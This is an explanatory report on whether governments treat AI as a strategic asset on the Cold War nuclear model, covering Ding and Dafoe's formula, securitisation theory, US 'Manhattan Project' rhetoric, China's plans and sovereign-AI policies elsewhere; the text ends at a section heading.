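# Treating AI as a Strategic Asset on the Cold War Nuclear Model: Effects on Funding, Secrecy and Governance

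## What does treating AI as a strategic asset mean?

A strategic asset is a good or technology that a state believes it must secure itself, because relying on markets alone would leave the nation vulnerable. Oil is the classic example. Several governments now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a strategic asset, and some politicians, company heads and researchers go further and compare it with the atomic bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI.

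People who use the nuclear framing see AI as a technology of national survival, comparable to the atomic bomb, and base policy on that comparison. A government can accept that AI is strategic and still think the bomb is a poor model for it.

### Frontier AI, chips and weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A company trains such a model by feeding a huge quantity of text and other data through a network of simple calculations and adjusting the numbers in the network until its output improves. This takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips and computing capacity used to train and run a model are known as "compute".

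Training produces a file of adjusted numbers, called the model's weights. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it, though running it still takes chips. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their weights for anyone to download, while others guard them closely. For a state that wants to control AI, the two obvious things to control are therefore chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories, and weights, which are valuable and easy to copy. Both appear in the proposals that Hatz reviewed, with chips in the role that uranium and plutonium have in nuclear control.

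Much of the discussion of survival concerns future AI systems more than present ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with human-level cognitive abilities, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in most intellectual work. AI is also a general-purpose technology that most of the economy can use, like electricity. Critics of the nuclear analogy rely heavily on this difference between AI and the bomb, which is a weapon.

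### The years that people borrow from

The nuclear and space episodes that come up in AI policy fall within little more than thirty years.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1938 | Chemists in Berlin discover nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom. |
| 1942–46 | The US Army runs the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb. The first test and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki follow in the summer of 1945. |
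| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its own bomb and ends the American monopoly. |
| 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. |
| 1968–70 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature and, two years later, enters into force. Most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. |
| 1969 | Two American astronauts walk on the Moon. |

From 1947 to 1975, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned, promoted and regulated nuclear technology in the United States.

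An arms race is a competition in weapons, such as the American and Soviet build-up of bombs and missiles, while a technology race is a competition to be first with any capability, such as landing on the Moon. Journalists and politicians like to speak of an AI arms race. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the phrase for AI competition as a whole because AI is not a specific weapon, but agree that the wider competition could include an arms race in military applications.

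### Ding and Dafoe's definition

"Strategic" is an easy word to hand out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on defending AI systems against attack, describes AI as emerging as "a strategic asset", and hundreds of policy papers have used the phrase about one technology or another. The most careful attempt to pin it down comes from two political scientists then at Oxford. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula:

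Strategic level of an asset = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. For example, a firm that invents a basic technique captures only part of the gain, so it spends less on such work than would be best for the nation. Nationalisation is the extent to which the cost or benefit falls on one country and not on its rivals; the term does not refer to state ownership here.

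Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any one of them is not strategic in Ding and Dafoe's sense. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most nations can build or buy one easily, so it creates no externality that needs government attention. A new brewing process might shut out competitors for years, but brewing is too small to affect the balance of power. ITER, the 35-nation fusion project, is important and no single firm could replicate it, but its findings will spread to every country.

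They distinguish three ways an externality can arise. Under the cumulative logic, high entry costs and long learning protect whoever is ahead, as with aircraft engines. Under the infrastructure logic, an asset raises productivity across the whole economy or military, as railways did in the nineteenth century, but no single firm gets enough of the benefit to invest as much as would be best for the country. The dependency logic covers essential goods that an adversary could cut off, as when the British blockade in the First World War kept Germany from getting Chilean nitrates, the raw material for explosives.

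Advanced chips are a good example because they satisfy all three. They are important because aircraft, radar, electronic warfare systems and the information industries all run on them. Few firms can afford the research and the factories (cumulative), and better chips improve the computers, machine tools and robots that other firms make (infrastructure). Only a small group of foundries can make the most critical chips, so an importing country could be cut off, and no individual chip buyer takes the full harm of that into account (dependency). That harm is also highly national, because a rival can inflict it without suffering equally. Ding and Dafoe therefore rate integrated circuits as strategic from 1980 onwards.

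The formula does not settle what to do next, because a policy that is right under one logic can be wrong under another. American firms held about half the world market for chipmaking machines. Washington could exploit China's dependence by restricting sales, but this would also shift revenue to European and Japanese competitors, and firms need revenue to stay ahead in an industry with cumulative advantages.

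For AI as a whole, Ding and Dafoe give most weight to the infrastructure logic and argue that dependency gets disproportionate attention. If AI follows the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, it will need decades and many complementary inventions to spread through the economy. In that case, long-term public investment and help with adoption seem more sensible than racing to be first.

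In a footnote, Ding and Dafoe remark that nuclear weapons may score low on externality, since states have perhaps already taken all the relevant costs and benefits into account. Nuclear weapons are clearly important, but governments build, own and answer for them, so private firms may leave no gap for the state to fill. Nuclear weapons, the model for the nuclear framing of AI, might therefore fail the best available test of a strategic asset.

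The formula is meant as a diagnostic aid. It can't be used for measurement because its factors have no units or agreed cut-offs, but it works well for exposing loose labelling. During the American rivalry with Japan in the 1980s, US officials counted cash registers and weighing scales as "high-tech" because of their industry category. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of high-tech industries, a trade deficit of $17 billion for 1985–88 became a surplus of $3.5 billion.

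### Securitisation

Scholars of international relations use the theory of securitisation to explain why a government would take the Manhattan Project as its model, which a test for market failure cannot do. Securitisation is the political act of presenting an issue as an existential threat to justify exceptional measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). They were less interested in whether a danger was real than in how it came to be treated as a security issue.

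Securitisation starts when a speaker with authority, typically a head of government, a minister or a senior official, declares that something with a claim to survive, most often the state, faces an urgent threat to its existence. An audience then accepts or rejects the claim. If it accepts, the speaker can take measures that normal politics would not allow. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a textbook introduction, illustrates this with France after the Paris attacks of November 2015. President Hollande declared the country at war with an enemy that threatened the whole world, and announced border controls and a state of emergency. The security forces received controversial new powers, and France increased its strikes in Syria.

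If the audience is not persuaded, the speaker has made only what the theory calls a securitising move. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) describes a scale with three positions. An issue can be outside politics, inside ordinary politics with its budgets and open argument, or securitised, where the usual rules are set aside, and it can move in either direction. An issue's position on the scale need not match the harm it does. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but of the two, only terrorism has led to mass surveillance and war.

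A securitised threat can be real, since the theory concerns how governments treat threats rather than whether they exist. E-IR states explicitly that the attacks in France happened and that the group behind them existed.

Securitisation theory is weak on who the audience is and what counts as its acceptance. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, finds the original criteria for acceptance vague and notes that there may be several audiences. Tony Blair took Britain into Iraq in 2003 with a vote of Parliament but without public support, so whether the threat was securitised depends on which audience counts. One proposal is to treat a change of policy as evidence of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, and nobody has said how large a change is enough. The relevant audience looks different in China. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues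 that the central government securitises AI to mobilise local governments, companies and intellectuals as well as the general public.

AI may be unusually easy to securitise. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that abstract threats meet little resistance when people have no direct experience to judge them by, and that security agencies can shape what the public hears by classifying information. Hardly anyone outside a few laboratories and agencies can check a claim about what a rival's next model will do, whereas voters can form some opinion of border controls.

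However, talk of AI and security does not always amount to securitisation in this strong sense. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded 25 American texts from government, technical organisations and the press. It separated threat language, which identifies an adversary and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, from risk language, which points to conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins and monitoring. Passages about security overlapped with passages about risk 145 times and with passages about threat 90 times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used mostly risk language. The sample is small, and word counts are weak evidence of which texts influenced policy, but the distinction is useful because an official can worry about AI and national security without asking for exceptional measures.

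### The security dilemma

Other states also notice exceptional measures and may respond to them. In the security dilemma, which John Herz formulated in 1950, one state's defensive measures make another less secure and provoke a matching response. Neither can be sure of the other's intentions, so each prepares for the worst, and both may end up less safe than when they started.

Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, traces one such sequence in AI. ChatGPT's success alarmed Chinese leaders, who feared both falling behind and losing control of political information at home. They regulated generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) and advanced China's own capabilities. DeepSeek's technical success then alarmed Washington. Since ChatGPT was a consumer product released by a company, the sequence suggests that such a dilemma can start without any government intending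 a military move.

### Four signs of the nuclear framing

Four signs can help show whether a government has adopted the nuclear framing or is only enthusiastic about the technology, but each resembles something governments do for other reasons.

The earliest sign is usually an official declaration, in which a head of government or a national strategy ties AI to the nation's survival and not only to growth or prestige. A named danger to the country's existence is better evidence than vocabulary alone, because the same word can have different associations in different places. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which words cluster together in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025, and found "safety" closest to "health" in the European Union, to "robustness" in the United States and to "stability" in China.

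Exceptional funding means public money well beyond the usual budgets for science and industry, justified by the government as necessary for national survival. The US government spent roughly two billion dollars on the Manhattan Project on those grounds. Private investment alone does not qualify, however large.

States control information by classifying research, restricting publication or deciding who may work on a subject. The nuclear precedents are compartmentalisation, which gives workers only the information they need for their own tasks, and Restricted Data, the American legal category that makes nuclear weapons information secret from its creation, whoever produces it. A company that hides its model weights from competitors is protecting a trade secret, a practice that predates nuclear weapons.

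State direction of developers includes orders about what to build and whom to serve. Its most extreme form is state ownership, which Congress chose for nuclear materials in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Ordinary product regulation is different from state direction, because a government can require certification for products such as lifts and toys without believing that national survival depends on them. Guo and Zhang describe the EU as governing AI as a product that needs certification.

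Declarations are the weakest evidence that a state treats AI as a strategic asset, because they are easy to make. In securitisation theory, they are the securitising move, while money, secrecy and state direction are the exceptional measures that suggest somebody accepted it.

### The problem of cause

Finding these signs does not show that the framing caused them. Suppose a government drops a planned safety rule for AI developers and cites competition with a rival. The rival may really be close behind, and the rule may really slow developers down. Developers may have lobbied against the rule because it would have cost them money. Or ministers may have come to think of AI as the new atomic bomb and could no longer defend any delay. A real threat, private profit and the framing itself can each lead to the same decision and much the same public explanation.

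*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that AI companies had thoroughly adopted the national-security framing when they advised the US government on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, argued that open markets and technological dynamism served national security best. The paper argues that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, the case against meaningful regulation becomes almost irresistible. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* reports that critics think the narrative exaggerates China's capabilities and promotes commercial interests. A firm's claim can be true even if the firm profits from it, but the profit is a reason to look for independent evidence.

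Securitisation theory is little help here. According to E-IR, its practitioners focus more on how a speaker persuaded an audience than on why the speaker tried. They also risk circular reasoning if they infer from a new policy that the audience accepted the threat as real, then cite that acceptance as the cause of the policy.

Some evidence can still separate the explanations, though none of it comes close to an experiment. If a policy was already under way before officials began to speak of survival, the framing did not start it but may have enlarged it. If a measure costs companies money, as export controls do for makers of chip equipment, it is hard to attribute to those companies' lobbying. It also helps to compare countries that face a similar rival but describe AI differently, or technologies that the same government describes differently.

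Ding and Dafoe concede the same difficulty in their own historical example. They think that American officials misjudged which machine tools were strategic in the 1980s, and that a better choice would have left the country less dependent on Japan. But Japan's economy then weakened, as did its machine-tool industry, and the American vulnerability disappeared regardless of which tools officials had chosen to protect.

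## Which governments treat AI this way?

Among the leading AI powers, only the United States has officials who regularly compare AI to the Manhattan Project. Chinese leaders could compare it to their own nuclear weapons programme, but their published plans are mostly about industry and adoption. Other governments usually talk about "sovereign AI", which tends to mean relying less on foreign suppliers.

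### American statements from 2024 to 2025

President Biden's officials discussed AI and national security without mentioning the atomic bomb. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) called AI "an era-defining technology" and warned that a slow government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". It made bringing in skilled foreign researchers a national security priority, told the intelligence agencies to look for weak points in the AI supply chain, and put the most sensitive instructions in a classified annex. The opening pages list radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion as earlier successes, but not the bomb. They also acknowledge that the recent advances in AI happened "mostly outside of Government", and that harm could come from accidents as well as enemies. The safety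 tests that Biden ordered for frontier models were voluntary.

Less than four weeks later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went much further. The top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American manufacturers must fill first. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted for the report.

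The commission can only make recommendations, and its plan would have paid private companies, whereas the Army owned the wartime project's factories. Its definition of AGI was also unusually demanding, as it included systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what most researchers call superintelligence. The report's introduction lists AI with chips, batteries, aviation and robotics as industries that Beijing subsidises in order to dominate them, but it doesn't describe a Chinese race to build such a system. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but the case for a race needed better evidence about what China was doing.

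US Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium, on 28 February 2025. He said the United States was "at the start of Manhattan Project 2" and had to win the AI race as it had won the first, according to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. After touring the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia that week, he spoke of a "great power competition" in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization*. By July he was posting that "the AI race is the second Manhattan project", as The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reported.

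Wright saw something more modest than a Manhattan Project at Oak Ridge. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes the day's main AI event, a "1,000 Scientists AI Jam Session" where researchers from nine national laboratories tried out models from OpenAI and Anthropic on scientific problems. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, also attended. Wright also had a departmental reason to like the analogy, since his department inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and a second project would naturally fall to him.

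President Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It opens by describing a race "to achieve global dominance", and its introduction recalls America's victory in the space race. Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative, in a statement quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to ‘win AI race’*. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable", according to the White House's *White House Unveils America’s AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan also describes scientific datasets as a "national strategic asset", as Hendrix notes in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (2025).

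The measures themselves are less warlike. *America's AI Action Plan*, published by the White House, gives the government the job of creating conditions in which "private sector-led innovation can flourish", chiefly by removing regulation and speeding up permits for data centres and power plants. The plan also promises secure data centres for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. But it encourages developers to publish model weights, which a government that saw those weights as the equivalent of nuclear weapons would be unlikely to do.

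On 24 November 2025, Trump issued an executive order calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), sets up a shared platform of federal computers, data and AI models to speed up research in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials and fusion, using whatever money Congress has already made available. Trump also told officials to develop policies on patents, licensing and commercialisation, and to look for opportunities to work with foreign scientists. The order includes rules for classified data, but most of its text would suit an ordinary science programme.

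A commentator at CAFE, a legal-affairs media company, sharply criticized the order. The commentator found it telling that Trump had chosen a wartime weapon as his model over Apollo or the Human Genome Project, and argued that the comparison claimed wartime authority when nobody had declared a war. However, McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, notes that members of the administration compared the mission's scale with both the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Some officials probably just picked the largest government projects that Americans remember with pride.

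Support for a second Manhattan Project extends into the armed forces. Major General Jake Kwon, a director of strategic operations at Army headquarters, and Benjamin Jensen, a think-tank researcher, argue for one in CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. They want the Army to help build data centres and power supplies, using reserve units for short surges, and to protect the sites from spies and hackers. They say the old model needs changing because AI developers already share the basic mathematics and model designs, so progress depends more on a large network of firms than on scientists in secluded laboratories. They also advise the Army to manage what adversaries see of this work, to avoid speeding up an AI arms race.

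### The term "super intelligence"

Trump announced a new official name for AI on 22 September 2026 (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*) and signed an order a week later. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Under the order, agencies must not acknowledge the old term wherever the law lets them avoid it.

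Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition of "super intelligence", which covers exactly the technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That law includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, such as a spam filter. The new name is therefore not a finding that machines have overtaken people. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, so the meaning could still change.

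Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI well beyond human ability. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) warns that this sense could be confused with the White House's. It mentions a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban the development of superintelligence, with penalties on a par with those for illegal nuclear weapons work. Sanders and Casar use the word as researchers do, but under the White House's usage, the same words would describe a ban on the whole AI industry. An American official who warns about China's "super intelligence" may mean only its chatbots.

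The new name does little to securitise AI either. The order justifies it by citing the technology's "limitless opportunities" rather than a danger to the country, and Trump told reporters that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. His language about the AI race is closer to the nuclear framing. Mediafax's *Donald Trump, delir pe tema inteligenței artificiale* reports that he claimed whoever wins the race wins everything, and later warned that the White House would regard people who kept using the old term as an enemy. By then he had also created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence.

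On the day of the renaming, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits for frontier models, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the meeting that "we can win safely". A government that seriously believed one technology would decide everything might be expected to require more than voluntary commitments from its developers.

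### China's precedents and plans

China's counterpart to the Manhattan Project is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", its state-led programmes to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. Mao Zedong's government began the nuclear work in the mid-1950s with Soviet help. After Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960, Chinese scientists continued without them, testing an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. China launched its first satellite in 1970. Although the country was desperately poor, a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai could order ministries, factories and the army to give the work priority.

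Chinese officials draw a somewhat different lesson from "Two Bombs, One Satellite" than Americans do from the Manhattan Project, because China was catching up after a foreign supplier had cut off help, while the United States was trying to be first. That makes the Chinese programme an attractive precedent for a country that can't buy the best American chips. It's less useful as a guide to inventing something nobody has built, because China's scientists in 1960 at least knew that an atomic bomb was possible.

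Under China's "whole-nation system", the state concentrates people and money from across the country on one goal. China has used it for weapons and Olympic sport. Under Xi Jinping, officials speak of a "new-type" whole-nation system, in which the state sets targets and coordinates the work, but private companies do much of it. Its clearest use is in chips, where the goal is specific and foreign firms have already shown that it can be reached.

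AI became a national priority in China in July 2017, when the State Council, the country's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The previous year, many people in China had closely followed the Go match in which AlphaGo, a program built by the British company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. The plan described AI as a strategic technology that would lead the future, and tied it to national security and competitiveness. China was to match the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than one trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

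Most of those targets are economic, and the strategic language helped with the domestic mobilisation that Zeng describes. Provincial officials, who compete for Beijing's approval, responded with their own plans, funds and industrial parks. A Chinese document that sounds like a challenge to Washington may therefore be written mainly for provincial officials.

The latest major policy, "AI Plus", focuses even more on use. In August 2025 the State Council set out how to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It wants more than 70 per cent of the relevant sectors to use new AI devices and software agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. This follows what Ding and Dafoe call the infrastructure logic.

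### Is Beijing racing towards superintelligence?

American advocates of a crash programme usually assume that China is running one or soon will be, and they have some evidence. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing "tongyong" AI, a phrase that can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. The city of Beijing published measures to promote it the following month, and a state-backed institute there uses the phrase in its name. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further and described superintelligence as the goal. Chinese companies have since stayed close enough to the American frontier that their ambitions should be taken seriously.

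But most of the evidence about the Chinese state, as distinct from its companies, points to adoption. When the Politburo studied AI in April 2025, Xi called for the whole-nation system and self-reliance, and in the same passage for a focus on applications. CAFE's commentator argues that Washington may be running the wrong race. By that account, China is putting its effort into robots and other machines, with some 295,000 industrial robots deployed by 2024, several times the American figure. Chinese companies also publish the weights of capable models, which wins users in developing countries but is hard to reconcile with a plan to monopolise a decisive weapon.

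Neither set of facts settles the question. China has had limited access to advanced chips, so its emphasis on adoption could be a choice or a response to the shortage. If the shortage ended, its leaders might fund much larger training runs. A state can also promote AI in factories while its companies try to build the most advanced models. And published policy is a poor guide to military work, which the Chinese government would try to hide.

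On the public record, China is a determined competitor in AI, with a national policy of adoption and several companies that want to build AGI. There is no good public evidence of a centrally directed Chinese Manhattan Project for superintelligence. American policy can reasonably assume strong Chinese competition, but a policy that depends on such a project existing is poorly supported.

### Sovereign AI in other countries

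Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor whom the British government later appointed to chair its AI Safety Institute, predicted in his 2018 essay *AI Nationalism* that governments would start to protect and promote their own AI industries. Many have done so. In line with Ding and Dafoe's dependency logic, most of these governments fear that a foreign company or state could raise the price, withdraw the service or set the rules.

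In January 2025, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, adopted an action plan to make the country an "AI maker, not an AI taker". He followed it with a small Sovereign AI Unit to support British capabilities. In February the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. It has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so its pursuit of sovereignty evidently doesn't exclude American companies.

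France talks of strategic autonomy, a phrase it has long used for defence. It has its own frontier developer, Mistral. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment, nearly all of it private. Nuclear technology came up, but as a source of electricity for data centres. At the same summit, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, compared the EU's planned computing centres to CERN, the European physics laboratory where scientists from many countries share equipment and publish their results.

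India's main concern is affordable access. In 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of a little over 100 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion), to subsidise computing for start-ups and researchers and to support models that work in Indian languages. South Korea aims to join the United States and China among the top three AI powers. Its government runs a competition in which domestic firms build foundation models, the large general models on which others base their products, and helps them get chips. Although South Korea borders a nuclear-armed enemy, its leaders have talked about AI mostly in terms of industry rather than national survival.

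Of the governments that call their AI "sovereign", the Gulf states have the weakest claim to the word. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have oil money, cheap energy and state investment funds, and both have paid for Arabic models and very large data centres. But they buy American chips, which need export licences from Washington, and they host American companies. G42, the UAE's leading AI firm, removed Chinese equipment from its systems to reassure American partners. The Gulf states prefer this dependence to their previous one, and in return they get influence and a source of income after oil.

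### The four signs, country by country

| Country | Declaration tied to survival | Exceptional public funding | Control of information | Direction of developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong: repeated Manhattan Project comparisons and talk of dominance | Weak: private money leads, and the Genesis order set no budget of its own | Partial: some classified work, but official support for open weights | Partial: contracts, a voluntary accord and limits on chip exports |
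| China | Partial: AI is strategic and tied to security, mostly within plans for growth | Partial: large industrial support, but no known crash programme for AGI | Partial: secrecy around military work, while leading firms publish weights | Strong: approval of public chatbots, political guidance and pressure to use Chinese chips |
| United Kingdom | Weak: a "maker, not a taker" | Weak: modest funds for domestic capability | Weak: ordinary security rules | Weak: cooperation agreements |
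| France and the EU | Weak: autonomy and competitiveness | Partial: shared computing centres, justified by industry and science | Weak: rules that favour disclosure | Weak: product regulation |
| India | Weak: access and development | Weak: subsidised computing | Weak | Weak: grants and selection of model builders |
| South Korea | Weak: a place in the top three | Partial: public support for national models | Weak | Partial: a state-run competition |
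| Gulf states | Weak: life after oil | Strong in scale, but justified as investment | Partial: security terms attached to American chips | Strong: the state owns or backs the main firms |

The ratings are judgements, and another observer could change several of them by a step. No country scores "strong" on all four signs. The United States makes the strongest declarations but leaves most of the funding and decisions to private companies. China's government uses calmer language and exerts firmer control, though the Communist Party also directs industries that nobody compares to nuclear weapons. Gulf rulers spend state money on AI, but they also spend it on airlines and football clubs.

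The American rhetoric also came too late to have started the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The US government imposed them in October 2022, two years before the commission proposed its Manhattan Project. Fear of losing a technological lead was enough to start that policy, though the nuclear language may have made it easier to extend or defend.

### Officials and company leaders who reject the comparison

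Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia and one of the bluntest critics of the nuclear analogy, has dismissed comparisons between his company's chips and atomic bombs, correctly noting that an enormous number of people already own Nvidia hardware. At the White House in September 2026, he spoke instead of the largest infrastructure build-out in history, which likens AI to railways and power grids. This view serves his interests, because he wants permission to sell chips abroad and would not get it if governments treated them like bombs. The Manhattan Project comparison similarly serves companies seeking government contracts.

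Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the comparison. He argues that nuclear weapons are meant to destroy, while AI is meant to extend human intelligence. This is a good reply to people who loosely compare AI to bombs, but a weaker one to people who worry about accidents or misuse, because a technology can do great harm without being designed to.

Officials have been more careful. Ben Buchanan, who advised Biden on AI, stressed in 2025 that the Defense Department hadn't paid for this technology, as it had for nuclear weapons, early space systems and much of modern computing. He thought AI mattered greatly to national security, but argued that the government couldn't expect to control, or even fully understand, something it hadn't built.

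*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) rejects a Manhattan Project for AI but keeps the rest of the nuclear analogy. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They warned that an American crash programme would alarm China and invite sabotage, and instead proposed a form of deterrence modelled on mutual assured destruction.

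## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

The case for treating AI as the United States once treated the atomic bomb depends on five premises:

- The first to succeed gains a decisive advantage.
- Few countries or companies can build the technology.
- Those that have it can keep rivals from copying it.
- Misuse or failure could be catastrophic.
- A state can own the technology and direct its development.

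Advocates rarely state all five claims, and different policies depend on different ones. A crash programme to reach superintelligence first makes little sense unless being first brings a large reward, while the case for safety rules requires only that AI is dangerous.

### A decisive advantage for the first to succeed

The United States had a monopoly on the bomb for just over four years, and it gained less power from it than one might expect. The Soviet Union still installed communist governments across eastern Europe, and it blockaded West Berlin in 1948. In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project", a Financial Times column in Arabic translation), the historian Tooze (2026) points out that the first bombs could destroy cities but not civilisations. The hydrogen bomb, which threatened humanity as a whole, came in the 1950s.

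Nuclear weapons have an unusual threshold. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, a country either has them or it doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. The commentary cites the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as a sign of how much that threshold matters. But the threshold is a reason to get the bomb, not to get it first. China still got a deterrent even though it tested its first bomb 19 years after the United States.

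AI has no such threshold so far. Its usefulness rises with its performance, as an engine's or an aircraft carrier's does, so a slightly better model gives a slight edge. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, a Lawfare article by two former US officials, call it "dangerous and misguided" to think of AGI as a "wonder weapon" that would bring decisive advantage merely by existing. They expect the country that applies AI most widely to gain the most from it. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the frontier models America is betting on could already be losing ground to cheaper open ones.

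AI Frontiers concedes that superintelligence might be different. If AI systems took over AI research, each generation could build the next one faster, and a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, warned in November 2026 that forthcoming models could start to improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A runaway lead should show up as a steadily widening gap between the leaders and everyone else. The gap was still a matter of months in late 2026, but this is only weak evidence against a runaway lead, since the process could begin later.

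People who want a bigger lead can't say how big it should be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington where several people said the United States should get further ahead of China so that it could then slow down. When Qian asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", which doesn't specify a size either. If a lead becomes decisive at some size, its advocates should be able to estimate that size at least roughly.

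### How few can build it

Building the most capable models takes resources that very few organisations have. American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese firms around 10 per cent, according to an essay in Foreign Affairs. The American company Nvidia dominates chip design. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

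Getting close to the frontier takes much less computation than reaching it. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 and published the model's weights. Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scores 150. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computation to train as GPT-5, although it labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

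The nuclear counterpart to chips is fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. A country needs large, specialised plants to produce it, and every nuclear weapon requires it, whatever its design. AI Frontiers describes the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders can't get elsewhere.

Chips fit this description partly and perhaps temporarily. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies have rented computing capacity in other Asian countries, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to chips made by Huawei. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who wrote one of the main proposals for controlling AI through chips, accept that chips are harder to detect than uranium because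 they aren't radioactive. They also see no real nuclear parallel to the release of model weights. Any number of people can download a published file, whereas fissile material can't be downloaded and is destroyed when a bomb explodes.

### Keeping rivals from copying it

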